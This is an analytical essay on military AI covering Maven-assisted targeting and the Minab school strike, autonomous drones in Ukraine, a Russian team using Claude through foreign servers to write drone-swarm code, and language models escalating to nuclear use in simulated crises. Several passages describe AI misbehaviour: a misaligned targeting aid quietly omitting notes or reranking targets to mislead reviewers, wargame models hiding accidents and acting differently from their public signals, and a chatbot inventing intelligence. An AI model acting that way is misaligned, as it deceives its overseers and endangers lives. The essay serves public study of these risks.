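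That last reason does not apply to buildings. American planners had decades to check the fixed sites on their lists, and 50 analysts could do 1,000 two-hour reviews in one working week. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

Two people familiar with Maven said that speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which presumably saved American and Israeli lives. It is more doubtful that speed helped to win the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces. Feldstein thinks that leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards victory.

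### What the reviewers know

More review time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something new about the target. An analyst who spent two hours rereading the database entry for the Minab site would have become more confident that the site was a naval facility.

In a second hypothetical calculation, a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 (5 per cent) are wrong, and a person reviews every proposal.

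| Reviewers | Share of errors they catch | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One, with independent information | 90% | 5 |
| One, with the same stale data as the system | 10% | 45 |
| Two, both with the same stale data | 10%, because they catch the same errors | 45 |
| Two, each with a different independent source | 99%, if they miss different errors | 0.5 on average |

Every row has a human in the loop, but the number of wrong strikes varies by a factor of 90. The percentages are invented and only illustrate how the process works, since nobody has published the real ones for Maven. The third row is closest to the press accounts of Minab, where several people looked at the site and their agreement added little.

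Better software could achieve the same result as better reviewers. If a new version made only five wrong proposals in 1,000, reviewers with stale data would let 4.5 of them through on average, slightly fewer than careful reviewers let through with the old version. A military might reasonably prefer to spend its money on better software. But it would first have to measure the error rate correctly, which requires knowing what is really at each location. If testers checked Maven's answers against the old database, they would count the school as a correct identification.

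If a force uses the time AI saves to strike ten times as many targets, it will make ten times as many mistakes, assuming the same error rate and quality of review. Crootof makes a similar point about software amplifying both human errors and its own.

### What makes approval meaningful

Meaningful human control over a proposed strike means that the person approving it has enough time to consider it, has some information from outside the system, can refuse, and must answer for the result.

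Independent information could be a recent satellite image, a search of public maps, or a call to an analyst who knows the area. Any of these might have been enough at Minab. The UN inquiry concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because those responsible had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The Pentagon has declined to comment on this finding, and an administration official said the United States does not target civilians.

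Officers can already reject a target, but their authority to refuse depends on who has to prove what. If a strike goes ahead unless the reviewer shows that the target is civilian, it will go ahead when information is missing. Requiring someone to confirm the target with recent evidence would make the strike wait instead. Reviewers must also be able to refuse without harming their careers, which is difficult in a headquarters that measures its success in targets per day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so they don't get them.

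Accountability is the condition for which the evidence from the Iran war is worst. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what role Maven had played, and it has not answered publicly. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers were holding back the investigation into the Minab school until after the elections of 3 November. Amnesty International USA notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit the secretary's travel money until he released it. Correcting a system's mistakes also requires a record of when people used it. Yet in the case of a death in US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

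A commander who approves a target in good faith on bad intelligence has not committed a crime. Crootof accepts that international law should not punish people for honest accidents, but she objects that this leaves victims with no remedy and institutions with little reason to improve. She proposes a compensation system that doesn't depend on proving a war crime. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. A complete pause could leave troops without support during a battle, but a narrower rule could suspend only strikes that depend on the same database, or the same kind of old entry, while staff recheck the data.

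### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. People sometimes cite it as a guarantee that a human will approve every American attack, but it requires less than that. Its main demands are these:

- Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".
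- Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and there must be clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before deployment.

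The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, which is sensible because the policy has to cover both a ship's defensive gun and a long-range drone. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

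The strictest part of the directive doesn't apply to a strike like the one on Minab, because neither Maven nor a Tomahawk flying to approved coordinates is an autonomous weapon. The law of war and the general duty of care still apply, but the directive doesn't set a minimum review time, limit the age of the intelligence, or require the reviewer to consult anything other than the software's own display.

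Defense One wrote in March that Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets, but that Maven moved faster than people could validate them. A force can comply with such a policy on paper while human approval becomes a weaker check each year. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office meant to oversee responsible use of AI in the US military had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began.

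### Mistakes that people make without AI

Armed forces killed the wrong people long before AI advised them. Crootof describes an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both cases, the operators took ambiguous information as evidence that the target was legitimate. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

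The USS Vincennes case shows how hard it can be to divide blame between people and software. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected a correct identification, but Crootof says that the ship's system showed the airliner with a fighter jet icon and that the crew trusted it. In both accounts, the ship had correct data that the crew did not act on.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because software can compare years of satellite images and search public records much faster than an analyst can. This is plausible, and it would be wrong to withhold such tools from people who choose targets. A program that can only flag problems with a target also carries less risk than one that proposes targets. If it fails, the military misses a warning or delays a strike, though a missed warning does more damage once reviewers have stopped checking targets themselves.

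Human judgment has the advantage of context. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. A human guard would have found this behaviour more suspicious than walking. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now.

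The best arrangement probably uses both people and software, but the gain depends on their catching different mistakes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is hard to learn if a headquarters never tells its analysts which of their approvals were wrong. Lewis thinks checking results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

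### When the proposals come from a system with other aims

The Minab strike matters to the argument about catastrophic risk because the approval process failed to catch an ordinary mistake, even though the evidence of the error was public and nobody was trying to hide it. Nobody has suggested that Maven was misaligned, or that anything about Minab was deliberate.

Human approval failed at Minab, but it is still a large safety advantage because it protects against some serious failures. If a decision-support system malfunctioned and proposed bombing an ally's capital, an officer would refuse, whereas an autonomous weapon with the same fault might attack.

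The protection is much weaker against proposals that look reasonable. In September, Torpey described a case in which a chatbot told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The chatbot had made this up, but the US military nearly boarded the ship. Such a mistake could start a confrontation between two nuclear powers, and everyone who approved the operation would have believed they were preventing something terrible.

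Random errors are sometimes implausible, which gives reviewers a chance to notice them. A misaligned system that understood its reviewers could instead choose errors they were likely to miss. It would not have permission to fire, but its influence over what the commander reads would give it considerable power. It could leave an inconvenient note out of a summary or move a target up the ranking. With such a system, the 90 per cent in the calculation above would be much too high.

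Human approval can guard against such a system only if reviewers have sources that the system can't edit or filter, and if some reviewers examine the raw evidence before seeing its recommendation. This takes more analysts and more time, and armed forces buy decision-support systems to save both. This kind of review also becomes harder as the same software takes over more of the work, and Maven's AI tools already help judge whether a strike hit its intended target.

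## Attack drones in Ukraine that choose targets without a person

In Iran, a person approved every strike, even if the check was poor. In two reported attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine, the drones had no link to an operator, so no person could approve the strikes.

Pilots steer most attack drones in this war using video from the drone's camera. Both armies also use AI for the "last mile", in which the pilot picks a target and software keeps the drone on it during the final approach. In the two attacks, software reportedly chose the target as well. The evidence is fairly good for one attack and thin for the other.

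### A test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now has a drone company, described a test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, and switched to what their makers called "Terminator mode". Onboard AI then searched a set area and attacked what it found. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist nobody had any connection to the drones after that, not even a video feed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) quotes him describing the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and reports that the drones killed at least two soldiers.

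The only source for this account is a man who sells drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The drones had no video feed, so proof of what they hit would have to come from elsewhere, such as a surveillance drone.

A later admission makes the claim easier to believe. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. Lucorg's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, a repost of the interview, also reports that the tests included strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea and that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

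Even if the Bakhmut account is true, it may not be the first case. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) mentions a 2021 United Nations report suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the southeastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer of The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

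Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- The minicomputer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation, and officials said that its code showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

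Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do. The presence of a module does not show that a drone chose its own target, because a drone that only locks on to a target its pilot has picked also needs a computer. The missing antennas are better evidence that nobody was steering, although a drone without antennas could be flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that software chose the target therefore depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not examined. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Kramer's article does not show the one that killed the three people. That drone hit a wall on the way, so its final movement may have resulted from a navigation error rather than a choice of target.

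Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, had earlier said that full autonomy was far from the battlefield. She told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". Both descriptions can be right. People had already picked the petrol station, so the software had a much narrower choice than the drones near Bakhmut reportedly had.

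Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to prove the intent that international criminal law requires. That may be true of the particular deaths, but somebody did decide to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officers say that Russia has been aiming these test flights at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If they are right, Russia misused the drones, and more accurate software would not have prevented that.

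### Swarm software written with Claude

Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described another group of Russian developers building software for autonomous drones. From mid-May 2026 this small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write and test code for a swarm of exploding drones. It got round Anthropic's ban on users in Russia by sending its traffic through rented servers abroad.

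The planned system included:

- a shared memory, so that the drones could coordinate even if some of them failed
- a small language model on board to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base
- guidance software that used the camera to steer the drone into its target and order the detonation
- a module for locating enemy drone pilots by their radio signals.

The onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human involvement. The developers trained the image-recognition software on footage of the fighting in Ukraine, using the categories "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no category for civilians.

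The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any of it flew, and it does not connect the team with the attack in Zaporizhzhia. The dates make a connection unlikely, because Ukraine says Russia was testing autonomous drones over the city in May, the month the team started work. Anthropic found links between the team and a regional university but could not verify the developers' claims of state funding.

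The case therefore can't explain the Zaporizhzhia drone, but it suggests that a few programmers with access to a frontier model can now attempt software that used to require a large defence company. Anthropic banned the team's accounts, but Claude had been saving the code in the developers' own files, so the ban couldn't remove it.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and the other carrying the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer drowns out one or both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is also weakest when the pilot needs it most, because a drone close to its target is usually far from its pilot, low to the ground and near the enemy's jammers.

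Armies have several ways around jamming. They can connect the drone to its pilot with an optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. They can use last-mile software, which steers the drone to a target the pilot chose before the signal failed. Or they can let the drone find a target by itself. This last option also protects pilots, who have become prime targets and whose transmissions can give away their position. It requires fewer pilots too, which matters to an army short of people.

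A rule requiring human approval prevents more attacks as jamming increases. In a hypothetical force of 100 drones, obeying the rule means giving up ten attacks if jamming cuts the link to ten drones before their pilots can approve a target, and 80 if it cuts the link to 80. An enemy who knows that the force follows the rule also has more reason to jam, because each broken link stops an attack. The rule therefore prevents the most attacks where the fighting is fiercest, and commanders there will be under the most pressure to ignore it. Small Wars Journal expects that some may come to see taking humans out of the loop as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal permission.

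A person still chooses the target of both fibre-optic and last-mile drones, which weakens the claim that jamming makes full autonomy unavoidable. But last-mile drones are little help against a vehicle hidden deep inside a jammed area, because the pilot must see the target before the link breaks.

Jamming also makes such a rule hard to enforce. A remotely piloted attack can leave a video recording and a log of the pilot's commands. An autonomous drone that explodes without transmitting may leave neither, so an army could deny breaking the rule and an investigator would struggle to prove that it had. Zaporizhzhia was an exception because some of the drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer.

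### Three routes from small wars to loss of control

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, looked instead at civil wars, proxy wars and wars in which at least one side is not a great power, a definition that covers Ukraine. They asked whether such wars make it more likely that people will lose control of advanced AI, in the sense of no longer being able to direct or stop it, and proposed three routes:

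1. **Hasty deployment.** Time pressure and shortages may lead armies to use AI systems that are less safe. This depends on safety costing a lot in speed or capability, and on armies caring more about those than about having weapons that behave predictably.
2. **Wider affordances.** In a long war, a weakened state may use AI systems to replace missing staff in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system would then have more information and power. The effect could be small, or even reversed, if the AI assists people and they keep effective oversight.
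3. **Harder detection.** Armies hoping for a decisive advantage may deploy early in ways that are difficult to reverse, and many AI systems and people acting on one another make a failure harder to notice, trace and stop. Better monitoring, some of it by AI, could have the opposite effect.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to quantify it. All three routes depend on smaller states or armed groups getting AI systems capable enough to escape control.

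The drones in Ukraine support parts of this account. Russia appears to have tested an experimental weapon over an inhabited city, which is a very hasty way to deploy it. Software had the means to kill and permission to use them, and nobody could observe or interrupt it. But a program that recognises propane tanks has no hidden aims, and the worst it can do is fly to the wrong place or hit the wrong thing. Full loss of control would need a far more capable system, perhaps one that plans the missions of a whole drone force or writes its code. Anthropic's case shows that frontier models have begun to write such code.

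### Could drone swarms cause a global catastrophe?

Maas and colleagues considered whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe by themselves. They defined a catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near future, mainly because of cost and production.

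Maas and colleagues started their cost comparison from an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If a small killer drone costs $100 and half of all attacks succeed, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones. Those cost $20 million, or $40 million if delivery doubles the price. An American Minuteman III nuclear missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. They judged that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction, so a state that already had those would gain little, though swarms could be easier to obtain because they need no uranium or plutonium.

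They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. They accepted that mass attacks could become possible if the whole consumer drone industry switched to weapons, and that a government expecting a major war might raise production quickly.

That has now happened. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes a Pentagon official's estimate of Ukraine's production in 2026.

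| Drones | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack drones that armed forces worldwide would buy in ten years, as forecast in 2019 | 2,000 |
| Consumer drones sold worldwide in 2020 | about 5 million |
| Small attack drones Ukraine will make in 2026 | 6 to 7 million |
| Drones one Pentagon programme will order by February 2027 | just under 200,000 |

The limit on production that Maas and colleagues relied on no longer holds. Ukraine makes about 500,000 drones a month, or about 2,000 every three hours. The comparison with the 2019 forecast is not exact, because the forecast probably covered larger and more expensive aircraft. But Ukraine now makes more small attack drones in a year than the number of consumer drones bought worldwide in 2020. By Aguirre's arithmetic, killing one million people would take two million drones, or about four months of Ukrainian production.

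The price has not fallen as far. The Pentagon programme has $1.1 billion for its drones, or about $5,500 each. At that price and with Aguirre's other assumptions, killing a million people would cost $22 billion, which a major power could afford.

But his success rate looks far too high for the battlefield. In the spring of 2026, Fedorov put Russian losses at about 35,000 killed and wounded a month, and he attributes about 95 per cent of losses at the front to drones. If Ukraine uses 500,000 drones a month, it uses about 15 for each person killed or wounded. If a third of those people die, it uses 45 for each death, and a million deaths would take 45 million drones, or more than six years of production. These figures are rough, because they come from one side in the war and many drones attack vehicles. Civilians in an undefended city would also be much easier to kill than soldiers, who hide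 and shoot back.

Small attack drones also have a short range, so an attack on several regions of the world would need ships, aircraft or agents to carry them there. No one has shown that software can coordinate very large numbers of drones. In 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a Ukrainian swarm of three drones in combat. The reported attack near Bakhmut used ten.

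So Maas and colleagues were probably right about the near future, but range, coordination and defences now matter more than production. Swarms that could kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, at least 140,000, look much closer than they did in 2023.

Their comparison with nuclear weapons applies to whether a government would choose drones for mass murder, but not to an error or a hijacking. In those cases, the cost of the drones is no obstacle because an army has already bought them for ordinary fighting.

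Suppose every Ukrainian drone were autonomous and one day a faulty update made them all attack the wrong people. Most would be in crates, unable to attack until soldiers fitted batteries and explosives and launched them. If the army launches drones as fast as Ukraine makes them, about 16,700 would fly that day. They would hit about 1,100 people at the battlefield rate of one in 15, or 8,300 at Aguirre's rate of one in two. That would be an atrocity but not a global catastrophe, and soldiers would presumably stop launching drones once they realised what was happening.

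The person who launches the drone is therefore an important safeguard even when nobody approves its target. Plans for a robotic front line would weaken that safeguard. Fedorov wants sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets to replace much of the infantry. Resilience Media reports that his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on every frontline drone. Launchers that arm and release drones without a crew would greatly increase the number of drones that could fail at once.

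Drones could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident in this than in the routes to loss of control they describe. They expect wars like Ukraine's to speed up military competition between great powers and to spread skills to terrorists. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though so far it is human skill that has spread rather than advanced AI. Small Wars Journal warns that opposing swarms could escalate a fight faster than people can intervene, much as trading software has caused sudden stock market crashes.

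### Fewer dead soldiers, and perhaps more wars

The simplest argument for autonomous weapons is that they keep soldiers alive. Fedorov wants to leave combat to robots and drones wherever possible. "That is how we save the lives of our soldiers," he said. Drones already dominate a strip miles wide along the front, where anyone who moves may die. If a machine can hold a position there without a pilot nearby, people don't have to risk their lives holding it.

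*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that the same benefit could make wars easier to start. Voters and leaders dislike wars partly because their own soldiers die in them. If machines fight in their place, a strong country can invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and evenly matched rivals may start small clashes that grow into larger wars. A weak country that can no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

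This argument applies even if the weapons work properly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than human soldiers do, an assumption they consider optimistic. The problem they describe gets worse as the weapons improve, so better engineering can't solve it. They want armies to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield and to use autonomous weapons alongside people.

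Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, answered an earlier version of this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He found it "a little bit gross", since it relies on the deaths of soldiers like him to restrain politicians from going to war and would also be a reason to oppose body armour and medics. Remotely piloted weapons also keep soldiers out of danger, so banning autonomous ones would not remove the temptation. He also expected clashes between machines to be easier to settle, because a government can pay compensation for a lost robot but not for a lost soldier.

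Bogosian accepted that the argument might still be right and tried to work out when. If half of all war casualties are civilians, as he assumed, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the casualties in each war, and the total would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. Under his own model of how governments weigh up wars, total casualties would instead rise only if the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines made up more than a third of what governments regard as the total cost of war. He thought either outcome was possible, with robots doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

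That distinction applies in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government did not choose the war, so the prospect of easier fighting could hardly have tempted it to start one. For Russia, the same technology makes it easier to continue an invasion. Both armies are developing it, and neither can keep the benefit to itself for long.

### Defence against a larger army

An outnumbered country has a further reason to want autonomous weapons. Ukraine cannot replace its soldiers as easily as Russia can, and Fedorov's strategy was to use cheap machines to kill or seriously wound more Russians than Moscow could recruit. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he tells Kramer in *Enter the killer robots*, predicting that countries with them will be safe. The plan would spare Ukrainian soldiers, but it aimed to raise Russian losses from 35,000 to more than 50,000 a month, in the hope of shortening the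 war by halting the invasion.

Some Ukrainian commanders think a rapid move to robots ignores conditions in the trenches. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful. Nuclear weapons deter partly because only a few states can make them, whereas the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars.

The case for autonomy is strongest for interceptors that attack other drones, such as the long-range Shaheds Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. An interceptor that makes a mistake in an empty sky will usually hurt nobody. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, says that an autonomous system is more agile than a person and can spot a target sooner. Like a ship's defensive gun, an interceptor attacks a narrow type of target within a limited range, though a friendly aircraft could still stray into its path.

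Bogosian also doubted that autonomous weapons would be easy to hijack, because armies protect their equipment well and a machine that reasons as well as a soldier would be suspicious of strange orders. The claim about armies looks weaker after Zaporizhzhia, where the computer in a Russian weapon was not encrypted. Simple image-recognition software cannot judge whether an order is lawful, so the second reason does not apply to it.

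### Would they hit fewer of the wrong people?

Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could distinguish targets better than existing weapons do. An artillery shell cannot change course if a family walks into its path, whereas a drone with a camera could turn aside. Some experts cited by Kramer think weapons should eventually be required to have AI for this reason. Bogosian adds that human soldiers rarely deliberate over each target. They often fire at an area to make the enemy take cover, and they memorise rules for using force that work much like an algorithm.

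An autonomous drone may well be better than a shell at distinguishing legitimate targets, but worse than a drone with a careful pilot. How well it does so also depends on what the software looks for. A tank has a distinctive shape, but whether a person is a fighter, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender depends on behaviour and context. Fedorov's aides say that Ukraine's technology mostly identifies equipment rather than soldiers. Kokhanovskyy boasted that everything in the area would be dead, which describes a weapon that does not distinguish between targets and that people control only by choosing where to send it.

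To settle the claim, researchers would need to compare autonomous drones, piloted drones and artillery used against similar targets in similar conditions, including jamming, decoys and nearby civilians. They would have to count how many people each weapon wrongly killed or injured, per attack and per military target destroyed. The second figure matters if one weapon needs more attacks than another to destroy the same target.

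There are enough drone attacks in Ukraine to compare how often piloted and autonomous drones hit the wrong target. If piloted drones do so in 2 per cent of attacks and autonomous ones in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine makes more drones than that in a day. But researchers lack an independent record of who was at the scene, since an autonomous drone may destroy its own recording when it explodes. A second drone could film the attack, but somebody without a stake in the result would have to check the footage.

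Armies could learn a good deal about the software without letting it kill anyone. They could run it on piloted drones, record which target it would have chosen, and have independent reviewers examine every case in which it disagreed with the pilot. Testers could also try new software on Ukraine's more than five million annotated battlefield videos before using it in flight. But pilots filmed many of these videos where they expected to find the enemy, so the footage may include too few civilians to measure how often the software would mistake one for a soldier.

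## AI models in simulated nuclear crises and human control of launch

If an army's drones began attacking the wrong people, soldiers could at least stop launching more. But a single order could launch hundreds of nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall. Governments with nuclear weapons mostly promise that a person will always give that order. An AI system could still influence the decision by reporting that an attack has begun or suggesting how to respond.

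### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The computer signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) reconstruct the probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite was looking for the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American bases. It viewed the bases at a shallow angle, which should have kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensors. But that night the sun, the satellite and a base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. As more clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more missiles.

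Petrov had less than five minutes to decide. He believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew the satellite system was new and flawed, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. In the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, he credits his intuition and says that pure reasoning would have required him to report a real attack.

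The popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his part. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed this one. The more detailed evidence on Soviet procedure suggests that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate with whatever survived an attack, rather than launch its missiles as soon as it detected one, as some accounts hold. On a confirmed warning, leaders could have ordered their forces to get ready, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

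If that is right, Petrov spared his country a dangerous alert at a very tense time, but he was not the last barrier to war. The Soviet Union had two protections that night, and AI could affect both. One was an officer who knew things the satellite did not measure, and the other was a plan that let leaders wait.

### Three models and 21 crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

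Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set up longer games between three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. Each model led a fictional nuclear power, loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Every pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

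1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the more extreme action was unintended.

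This table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical use. The label is slightly misleading because a model could reach this level without using a nuclear weapon. The action at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but those at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions only three cases in which a model threatened cities before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so 95 per cent is probably close to the share of games with actual nuclear use. The figures for single models may be less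 accurate.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which its instructions included a warning of an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

No model made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had stood before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

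The accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, are the part of the study most like the events of 1983. The instructions invited a model that had an accident to consider telling its opponent, but none did. The opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Gemini, for example, treated one of Claude's accidents as part of a pattern of broken promises. If two such systems advised opposite sides in a real crisis, they could treat a technical fault as a reason to attack.

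### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline, apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win, though in half of them one side won outright well before then. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
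| Share of games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Typical (median) highest action | 175 | 900 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted on it, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. It was also restrained for most of the games that had a deadline, but struck near the end. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

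GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect this. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 might be hiding a real attack behind its repeated empty threats, but still predicted that it would hold back. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with a deadline.

Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. Whatever the cause, an armed force that tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have considered it very cautious. Real nuclear crises tend to have deadlines, because missiles take only minutes to arrive.

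### How the game encouraged escalation

The simulation gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game, so conceding usually hurt a side's chances of winning. Losses reduced a side's military strength, but civilian deaths did not count. A model could therefore win with a full nuclear attack, as long as its opponent did not launch one on the same turn.

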